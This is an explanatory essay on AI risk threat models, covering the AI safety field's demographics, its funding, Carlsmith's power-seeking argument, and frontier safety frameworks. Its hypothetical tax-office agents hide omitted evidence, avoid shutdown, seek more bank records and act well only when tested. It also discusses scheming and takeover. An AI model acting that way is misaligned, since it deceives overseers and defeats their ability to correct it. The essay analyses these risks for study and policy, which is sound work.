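# Whose ideas shape AI risk threat models, and whose are missing

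## What a threat model is and how its authors' background can shape it

A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about. The term comes from computer security, where an engineer who wants to protect a system first writes down who might attack it, what the attacker wants and how the attacker would get in. Researchers, companies and governments now write threat models for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. These accounts influence which tests a developer runs on a new system, which research funders pay for and which dangers a law mentions. Critics on the left, on the right and outside the rich countries have complained that the best-known threat models describe some dangers in great detail and omit others, and that these omissions result from their writers' training, politics and region. Defenders mostly answer that some dangers deserve more detail than others.

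Researchers use the term "threat model" in different ways. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say risk modeling should both lay out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe each path is. They mostly reserve "threat modeling" for intentional harm, such as an attack by a terrorist or a criminal hacker. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the term differently. In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah defines a threat model as a story of how developers arrive at very powerful AI, combined with a story of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. This definition excludes an account of wrongful arrests caused by face recognition,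 no matter how strong the evidence for it.

For comparing authors, it helps to use a looser sense of "threat model" that has six parts: a source of harm, the steps from that source to the harm, the people harmed, how severe the harm must be to count, the kind of evidence the author accepts, and a remedy. For example, a company might test whether its model could help a hacker attack a power grid. The source is the hacker. The steps run from finding a flaw in the utility's software to cutting the power, and the victims are the utility's customers. The company sets the threshold at large-scale damage and takes the model's score on hacking tasks as evidence. Its planned remedy is to refuse such requests and watch for suspicious accounts. Authors rarely spell out all six parts. Touzet and colleagues complain that published scenarios usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

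### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, most discussions sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse meant using AI to do harm on purpose.

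Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this pair left out a great deal. They wrote that both kinds of analysis tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain: the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Their historical example is the European railroad network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped bring on the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railroads mattered. AI could have a similar effect if it made one country's hidden nuclear missiles easier to find. A government that feared losing its missiles would have reason to strike early, perhaps without using AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared the situation to an avalanche,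 where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

They called this a structural perspective. AI changes the incentives people face, and existing incentives change how people build AI. They illustrated the second effect with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad to a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

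Both authors worked in political science and international relations, which may explain why they noticed incentives and rivalry where engineers had noticed faults. They argued that the people who think about AI policy should include social scientists and historians, who study bad outcomes that nobody intended.

Structural risk has since entered the standard lists, but it doesn't always get much attention there. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long plan from Google DeepMind for artificial general intelligence, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes (it causes harm without knowing), and structural risks. They then set structural risks aside, reasoning that each tends to need its own remedy and that a developer can do little about norms and institutions. Dafoe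 is one of the paper's thirty authors. His case is a reason not to read too much into an author's training, since what the author's employer is in a position to fix may matter just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, has three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions, and "systemic risks", which arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Structural accounts also include gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

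### Four ways a background can enter

"Background" here covers training, employer, politics, religion and region. Part of it is an ideological framework, meaning a set of assumptions about how society works and what has value. A trade unionist has one, and so does a philosopher who thinks mainly about the far future. Comparing threat models requires this neutral sense of "ideology", though the word is often an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) lists uses that range from a comprehensive worldview to false beliefs that prop up illegitimate power.

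The influence of an author's background is easiest to see in the unit of study. Machine learning researchers can run experiments on a model, so they look for the danger there. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) starts from the firm instead. It draws on three past technological disasters to argue that the danger lies in organizations, which can drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. Someone trained in Marxist theory might start from class, and a scholar of international relations from the state. The choice limits which remedies an author considers. For example, someone who studies the model may propose retraining it, which would not change a firm's deadlines.

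Authors also bring assumptions about what causes failures. The first commentators on the Uber crash had a theory of what goes wrong with such cars and found a fault to match it. Such assumptions may also divide AI experts. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts who had never heard of basic safety concepts were less worried about catastrophe, whose probability the field calls "P(doom)", and more inclined to see AI as a controllable tool. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. The survey's author suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism, but the correlation could equally arise because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

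A threat model also depends on what counts as catastrophic. Companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which safeguards each dangerous ability triggers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) observe that these frameworks converge on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions, contain no trigger for racial discrimination, however widespread. They trace the threshold to moral reasoning in which extinction outweighs everything else, and quote the physicist Max Tegmark saying that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Shah and colleagues limit themselves to severe harm for a more practical reason: nobody can wait to observe such a harm before deciding how to prevent it, so it needs different methods. That justifies treating severe harms separately,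 but it doesn't settle which harms are severe.

Standards of evidence also differ. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts probabilistic models of risk with structural accounts of harm, and narrow technical benchmarks with broader ways of evaluating a system. An engineer may look for a number, a historian for a precedent, and an ethnographer for interviews. Touzet and colleagues point out that existing attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on what researchers can measure than on which scenarios matter most, and that a model's test score is only an input to a risk estimate.

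It can be hard to tell whether the participants shaped a threat model's scope or were chosen to fit it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modeling and AI governance. It concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and parts of loss of control, and a footnote puts labor displacement and algorithmic bias out of scope. A group with more labor economists might have chosen differently, or the organizers may have chosen the subject first and then invited people who knew about it.

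### One tax office, six threat models

Suppose a national tax authority gives two jobs to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some agents choose which returns to audit and prepare the cases, and others decide appeals. Managers score all the agents on revenue recovered.

The example is invented, but it is close to a real case. In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case" and a person will decide*, Thornhill (2026) reported that an official of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said in November 2026 that the agency was piloting an agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. In that pilot, a person still makes the decision. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

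A misalignment researcher would ask what the agents have learned from the scoring. Perhaps cases succeed more often when the file omits evidence in the taxpayer's favor, and the agents have learned both to omit it and to hide the omission. The researcher would plant tax returns with known answers and observe how the agents handle them.

An AI ethics researcher would ask for audit rates by race, income and district. Poor households often can't afford an accountant, so agents that seek easy wins may audit them most.

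For a labor economist, the harm begins with the human examiners. The authority stops hiring juniors, the remaining staff lose bargaining power, and ten years later nobody knows the work well enough to check the agents.

A political scientist would consider how many officials a ruler once needed to harass opponents through the tax office. Any of those officials could refuse or talk to a newspaper, but if AI agents did the work, the ruler might only need to give one instruction.

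A religious conservative might object even if a machine made every decision correctly. On this view, an appeal is a plea to someone who can show mercy and must answer for the judgment, and a machine does not become such a person by being more accurate.

An official whose country bought the system from a foreign vendor would worry that the vendor's government could cut off the service or demand the data. The agents may also misread an economy where most people trade in cash and keep records in a language that the vendor barely covered in testing.

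Real people mix these types, and all six accounts could be true at once, but some fit existing risk categories better than others. Suppose a minister orders AI agents to audit opposition donors, and the developer built the agents with such orders in mind. The agents do what their developer intended, so this is not misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it. It is not misuse either, because their definition requires a user who goes against the developer's intent. Nobody made a mistake, so that category does not apply. Structural risk excludes harms that one person could have prevented by acting differently, and the minister could have prevented this one. Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not exhaustive, but a regulator who used them as a checklist would miss this case. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), a safety engineering paper,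 similarly objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended.

### Why origin does not settle truth

Concluding that a worry isn't real because only a certain kind of person would have it is an example of the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains when this reasoning fails and when something like it succeeds. If a belief came from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking or a magic eight-ball, the believer may lack justification, but the belief could still be true. An eight-ball, for example, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. To infer that the belief is false, one would need to show that the process was *anti*-reliable, producing falsehoods much more often than truths, and such processes are rare.

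Even if everyone who worries about power-seeking AI came from one philosophical circle, that would not make power-seeking AI unlikely. It would give outsiders some reason to put less weight on the circle's agreement, since people who learned from one another did not form their views independently. It would also give them some reason to doubt that the circle's list of dangers is complete. Surveys can test whether the AI safety community is really this uniform.

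The same standard applies to critics. Silva and Oduro draw on earlier work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces much of AI safety's intellectual ancestry to eugenics, and they conclude that the field's neglect of racism comes from these roots and is not an accident. This ancestry might explain the neglect, but it cannot show that loss of control is a fantasy or that racial harm belongs in a threat model. Their better evidence for including racial harm is that it has already happened. They cite a health care algorithm in use that referred too few Black patients for extra care. An omission matters only if the omitted pathway is real, and somebody has to show that with a mechanism and evidence. A stated limit of scope, like the one in Jackson and colleagues' footnote, is not an error in itself, but it becomes a problem when readers mistake a partial list for a complete one.

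### How widely to define "AI safety"

Much of this disagreement shows up in a dispute over what the name "AI safety" should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a wide definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They contrast it with a narrower conception, common in practice, that ties the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and with a third that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue partly that different harms can share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text, so a boundary between the two would divide a single problem. They also think the boundary affects who gets consulted and funded.

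*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that tying safety to extinction may drive away people who doubt the extinction forecasts but would support safety measures. An alternative is to give the narrow field its own name, as Critch and Krueger (2020) did with "existential safety" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject this, because they object to separating the field under any name. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has widened somewhat under criticism to include technical work on governance and the study of whole systems.

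Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that under a wide definition, work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects on merit would still put that work first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not come first. Their argument works only if people can agree on merit, which is doubtful when one person gives enormous weight to a small chance of extinction and another wants documented victims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave many questions of power and legitimacy outside the wide definition, because these are not naturally questions about reducing harm. The religious conservative's objection to the tax office, that a machine has no standing to judge an appeal even when it judges correctly, would probably fall outside it too.

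## Who works on AI safety and who funds it

So few people work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI that they can be counted one organization at a time. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of them do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behavior, and 500 do other work, such as governance or advocacy. In 2022 the split was about 300 to 100. The technical share therefore fell from three quarters to little more than half, so critics who picture a community of engineers are partly out of date. These categories reflect people's jobs rather than their training, however, so a physicist who moves into policy counts as non-technical. The total may also be too low, since a commenter thought the analysis had missed dozens of organizations, and the author promised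 to work on adding them.

Many more people would like to work on AI safety. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of the field it covers. The application numbers don't show what applicants studied, so the growth could come from sociologists and lawyers or just from more computer scientists.

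Two movements popularized AI safety. Effective altruism tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and rationalism tries to improve human reasoning. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an insider's complaint, says the people who started both movements were largely academics and tech workers, and that the resulting culture rewards the "lone genius" over people who build organizations.

### A survey of alignment researchers

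In spring 2024, when the field was smaller than it is now, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). The three work at AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research. They recruited almost all participants by posting on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, and offered to donate $40 per eligible respondent to an AI safety organization.

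Most respondents were under 30, and 84 percent were male. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The rest held a wide mix of views, many of which they wrote in. On a questionnaire about moral values, respondents gave little weight to tradition and a lot to compassion, while their scores for liberty were spread around the middle. More than 55 percent agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, though respondents had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about this.

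Berg and colleagues also write that men outnumber women 9 to 1. If 84 percent of respondents were men and the rest were women, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. Both figures could be right only if about 7 percent of respondents gave another answer or none.

The sample is a bigger problem. Williams, a respondent, had seen the survey promoted in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training program whose own funding was then in doubt. The $40 donation gave Williams a strong reason to fill it in, and Williams was unsure about qualifying as an "alignment researcher". The donation figures suggest that others had the same motive. AI Safety Camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 that AE Studio gave away, so at $40 each, 37 of 93 eligible respondents chose it. Only about 40 percent of the researchers had been involved for two years or more. A survey posted on LessWrong will also miss people who never read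 the site, who could easily include conservatives working on AI policy in Washington. Still, if the field were politically balanced, only an extremely skewed sample would have four conservatives out of 125.

Other polls of the community have had similar problems. According to one commenter, about five of the 14 researchers on the panel for *What is the alignment community thinking* seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or on whether digital minds can feel. Another commenter objected that *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people who had been invited partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, and who had then been given memos arguing for those ideas. The commenter guessed that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

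Respondents to the AE Studio survey also misjudged their own community. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but thought that most of their colleagues did. They overestimated how many colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable, so they thought the community was more doctrinaire than it was. Outsiders who know it from its most outspoken forum posts probably make the same mistake.

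### The money, and who counts as an expert

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, has been the field's most prominent funder. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna set it up. Between 2016 and 2023 it directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). That included $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and $14 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did much of the founding work on alignment.

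Transformer put the sum since January 2024 at more than $205 million. This now looks much too low, perhaps because grants reach the public database late. The *AI safety funder bulletin* on Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, finds $324.3 million in that database for 2025 alone, in 189 grants from the fund that handles most of the AI work, and $240.6 million so far in 2026. The database also omits a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution, announced in July 2026, which would bring the 2026 total above $400 million.

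Other donors also fund AI safety. The research nonprofit FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient Giving. US federal agencies, according to Transformer, have had little interest in alignment research, so most groups turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI.

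Taillandier and colleagues use Holden Karnofsky's change of position to explain how Open Philanthropy, which has roots in global health, came to fund AI safety. In 2011 Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. Karnofsky agreed with many of MIRI's views, but admitted to knowing little about AI and noticed that few people who should have known more endorsed the institute. By 2016, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had changed Karnofsky's mind. Karnofsky now saw the lack of endorsements mostly as a sign that the experts didn't exist yet, since no academic field had the relevant expertise and nobody had clearly thought harder about the matter than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

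Taillandier and colleagues attribute the decision to entrepreneurial intuition, the kind investors use when they back an unproven company. It could also have been an ordinary change of mind, since many AI researchers had signed the letter. Either way, the decision gave a small group of outsiders the money to build a field and a large say in who would count as an expert in it.

The study draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans through technology), and another 15 about AI safety. Some interviewees were frank about credentials. One said that hedge fund people had started GiveWell, that philosophers had started the pledge organization Giving What We Can, and that Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school, "so, everybody is self-taught". This interviewee thought it was fair to criticize people for this,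 but that they had largely made up for it.

Two computer scientists described AI safety as more a moral choice than a scientific one. One, a graduate student, had found the arguments hard to reconcile with what they knew of machine learning, but was persuaded after thinking about population ethics, which asks how much the welfare of possible future people matters. The other, a professor, said that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that the lab would lose its funding as a result. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2021, and many people in the field today would find the professor's worry odd.

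### Forums, forecasts and prizes

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing and judging knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography. A summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists four sites: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prizes.

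Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the path with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing AI risk. The student later builds language models at a tech company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Nobody has to coerce or deceive the student, but the friends and the people who recommend the books and give career advice all share a premise, and the student may rarely meet a well-informed person who rejects it.

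A 2022 contest shows how closely the four sites can connect. The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, until FTX went bankrupt. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, it published its own forecasts, including a 15 percent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or see its future drastically curtailed. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7 percent or up to 35. Entrants could publish elsewhere, but the announcement asked them to post or link their work on one of three community forums. The fund offered the same amount for lowering its estimate as for raising it, which is unusual and to its credit. But the prize was only for changing a few forecasts about when AGI would arrive and whether people would lose control of it, so there was no prize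 for arguing that the main danger was mass unemployment.

Ahmed is also concerned about disclosure. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching without asking what ideological project was behind it. Ahmed and colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

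The critics also have a standpoint. Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers who focus on speculative risks have less time for problems with testable solutions. Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors had gathered work on power in AI that was having trouble finding a publisher. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, loosely described the group as part of the AI ethics community and said that contributors had helped review one another's papers. Much of Ahmed and colleagues' worry about AI safety concerns this same practice of like-minded people checking each other's work. This doesn't make their description of the field wrong, and much of it matches what insiders say about themselves.

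### The charge of insularity and the defense

Transformer, itself close to the field, develops this complaint. Funders and researchers live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and many are friends or partners. Staff also move between organizations. The founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, came from the companies that build them, and others came from Coefficient Giving and the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. In such a setting, people can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can dominate. Transformer quotes researchers who compare the study of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted to find language in chimpanzees read too much into their behavior.

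David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits new members once existing members trust them, and having a job in alignment isn't enough to get in.

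Defenders of the AI safety community have a good explanation for its past isolation. Until quite recently, Krueger says, most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The community had to build its own institutions because universities wouldn't accept it, and it worked on the problem almost alone for close to a decade. But this explanation is becoming less convincing, because Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students.

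The more current defense is speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. These are strong reasons to post results at once, but much weaker reasons to show drafts only to friends, since a stranger can read a forum post as quickly as a colleague can. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to share their research materials publicly, which would take little time and let outsiders check claims that now rest largely on reputation.

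The AI safety community does argue in public, and its funders have paid people to disagree with them, which few foundations do. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to a contest on AI risk and gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, saying it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its own grants. However, as with the Future Fund's prize, the funder chose the question, and open debate on a set question can leave its underlying assumptions unexamined.

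### From the members to the models

Surveys and interviews establish fairly well that the AI safety community has been young, male, mostly left of center and closely networked. The claim that these traits shape its threat models is an inference, and the evidence for it is thin. Berg and colleagues report that men and women in their sample differed on core questions, including whether alignment research needs an engineering-style background. But they call the whole project exploratory, and their sample included only between 12 and 20 women.

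Selection may also explain part of any match between the field's members and its threat models, as with the workshop Jackson and colleagues reported on. For instance, the graduate student in Taillandier's study chose AI safety because of a view about future people.

The influence of funders and employers on research is easier to see than that of demographics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally, on the tastes of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Berg's respondents were most excited about interpretability and tests of model behavior, though Berg and colleagues suspect the appeal is quick, measurable and prestigious progress. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff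 closely reviewed papers before release, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but it describes an employer directly changing what people study. It also suggests a bias toward good news, while critics of AI "doomers" usually allege the opposite.

People with similar careers also don't all fear the same thing. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence, and several named insularity among the field's mistakes. The interviewer looked for diverse opinions, so this group may be more divided than the field, and nobody from MIRI was available. Everyone interviewed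 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The study didn't include people who don't, and they might have listed quite different dangers.

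## The misalignment model and the company frameworks built on it

The AI safety community is best known for the misalignment threat model, in which people build AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and can no longer correct or stop them. Researchers have worked out this model in more detail than most others, and parts of it now appear in company rules and European regulation.

The tax agents from the earlier example pursue revenue because training rewarded them for recovering it, although the tax authority wanted them to collect taxes fairly. If they were much better planners, and understood how the authority works and who could switch them off, they would avoid shutdown and seek access to more bank records, even though nobody rewarded them for either. An agent recovers nothing after a shutdown, and it recovers more with more records. The agents would also behave well whenever they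 detected a test, since failing would mean retraining. Managers who saw only good test results would give the agents more authority, and might not notice the problem until the agents could block any correction.

Carlsmith (2021) wrote the best-known careful version of this argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith stresses that this danger differs from ordinary accidents because a capable agent with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to fix the problem, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up. Developers also might not get a second try.

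### Where the steps come from

The idea of an agent with a fixed goal owes much to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theorists usually describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nothing in the mathematics restricts what the agent values. Nick Bostrom made this into the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a system programmed to lose at chess won't discover that it ought to win just because it becomes smarter. However, the thesis only concerns what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice.

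Carlsmith keeps Bostrom and Yudkowsky's central worry but tries not to rely on utility functions. He also gives less weight than some earlier writers to a sudden jump in AI abilities or a single system taking over the world.

Economics helps explain why anyone would deploy such a system. A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit, while other people would bear most of any damage, as with carbon emissions. If making a system safe costs money or reduces its abilities, careful companies may also fall behind careless ones.

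Much of the evidence comes from machine learning. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) strongly criticize research on scheming but accept that systems trained on a poorly specified reward are prone to misalignment. They cite a large literature on models that meet an objective as written but miss its purpose, or learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

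Decision theory and machine learning both typically start with one agent acting on an environment, and this affects what the misalignment model treats as the source of power. Carlsmith's background picture is that intelligence gave humans control over the planet, so something more intelligent could take that control away. In the footnotes, Carlsmith raises an objection an anthropologist might make, that a single uneducated human would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments and that human power comes from culture, technology and trade. Carlsmith concedes that the picture might mislead on this point.

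### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. He gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
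|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
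| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. Low and high guesses for the premises' probabilities give results from about 1 to 40 percent, and Carlsmith says the central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on mood. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to above 10 percent.

Machine learning researchers are the obvious people to ask about premise 1 and about how hard it is to make a system safe. Premise 6 is an ethical claim. Premise 2, the second half of premise 3, and much of premises 4 and 5 concern companies, markets and governments. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false, largely because smaller accidents may come first and because companies and regulators have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. The main reason for thinking premise 4 is true is that some actors will be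 less careful than others and that countries coordinate badly, as they have on climate change.

Even with the first three premises unchanged, the institutional part can change the product a great deal. If good regulation halved the probabilities of premises 4 and 5, the product would fall to about 1.3 percent. If institutions did so badly that both probabilities rose to 90 percent, it would be 16 percent.

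An economist who studies regulated industries would be useful here. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first to market, yet Carlsmith notes that this hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety, perhaps because of regulation and legal liability. Carlsmith also points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have avoided human cloning, but says in a footnote that this history is only an impression. A historian could say how much those cases depended on public fear, cheap alternatives or a small number of suppliers. Carlsmith thanks mostly alignment researchers and Open Philanthropy colleagues for their input.

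Their wider circle mostly wanted a higher probability of catastrophe. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought that 95 percent confidence in avoiding disaster was far too high. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that Carlsmith asks how catastrophe might happen, when the harder task is to reach a state where it is extremely unlikely. Splitting catastrophe into many necessary steps can make it look less likely than it is, especially if it could happen in several ways. These criticisms are reasonable, but Carlsmith says that friends and colleagues are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about the problem, and an outside economist might have spent as much effort arguing for a lower probability on premise 4.

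### How the model became company policy

METR, the testing nonprofit, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. One of Anthropic's early thresholds for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Sixteen companies promised to write frameworks at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The number that had written one more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

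METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. It largely supports Silva and Oduro's observation of convergence, but the companies agree less on loss of control than on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only Naver and xAI list loss of control by name. Google DeepMind lists misalignment, and five other companies list related dangers, such as AI that automates AI research or copies itself to new servers. Meta and G42 list only cyberattacks and weapons. Two frameworks mention discrimination. Cohere's covers outputs that result in illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, which leads to mandatory review by an ethics committee, as Silva and Oduro report.

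Some of these documents have since changed. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The misalignment threshold follows the older theory closely. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the first such systems to be inside AI companies, where they could influence how developers train and test their successors.

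The policy also addresses the institutional side of the argument. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful developers might end up in front. Carlsmith has a similar worry about competition, but in Anthropic's case it led the company to promise less.

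Law can widen the list of risks a company covers, as it did at OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses for the most serious risks, and left it to product rules and investigations of misuse. In July the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, providers of the models the code covers must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, covers all four. It has graded tiers of danger for the first three but none yet for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

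Early drafts of the code had a longer list of risks that included infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Providers must still look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. But a provider has to assess discrimination only if it identifies it as a systemic risk, whereas every provider has to assess loss of control.

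At least some supporters of the early company policies wanted this kind of influence. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the hope that voluntary practices would serve as a "floor" for regulation if governments took AI risk seriously. The idea went from a small nonprofit to an EU code in about two years.

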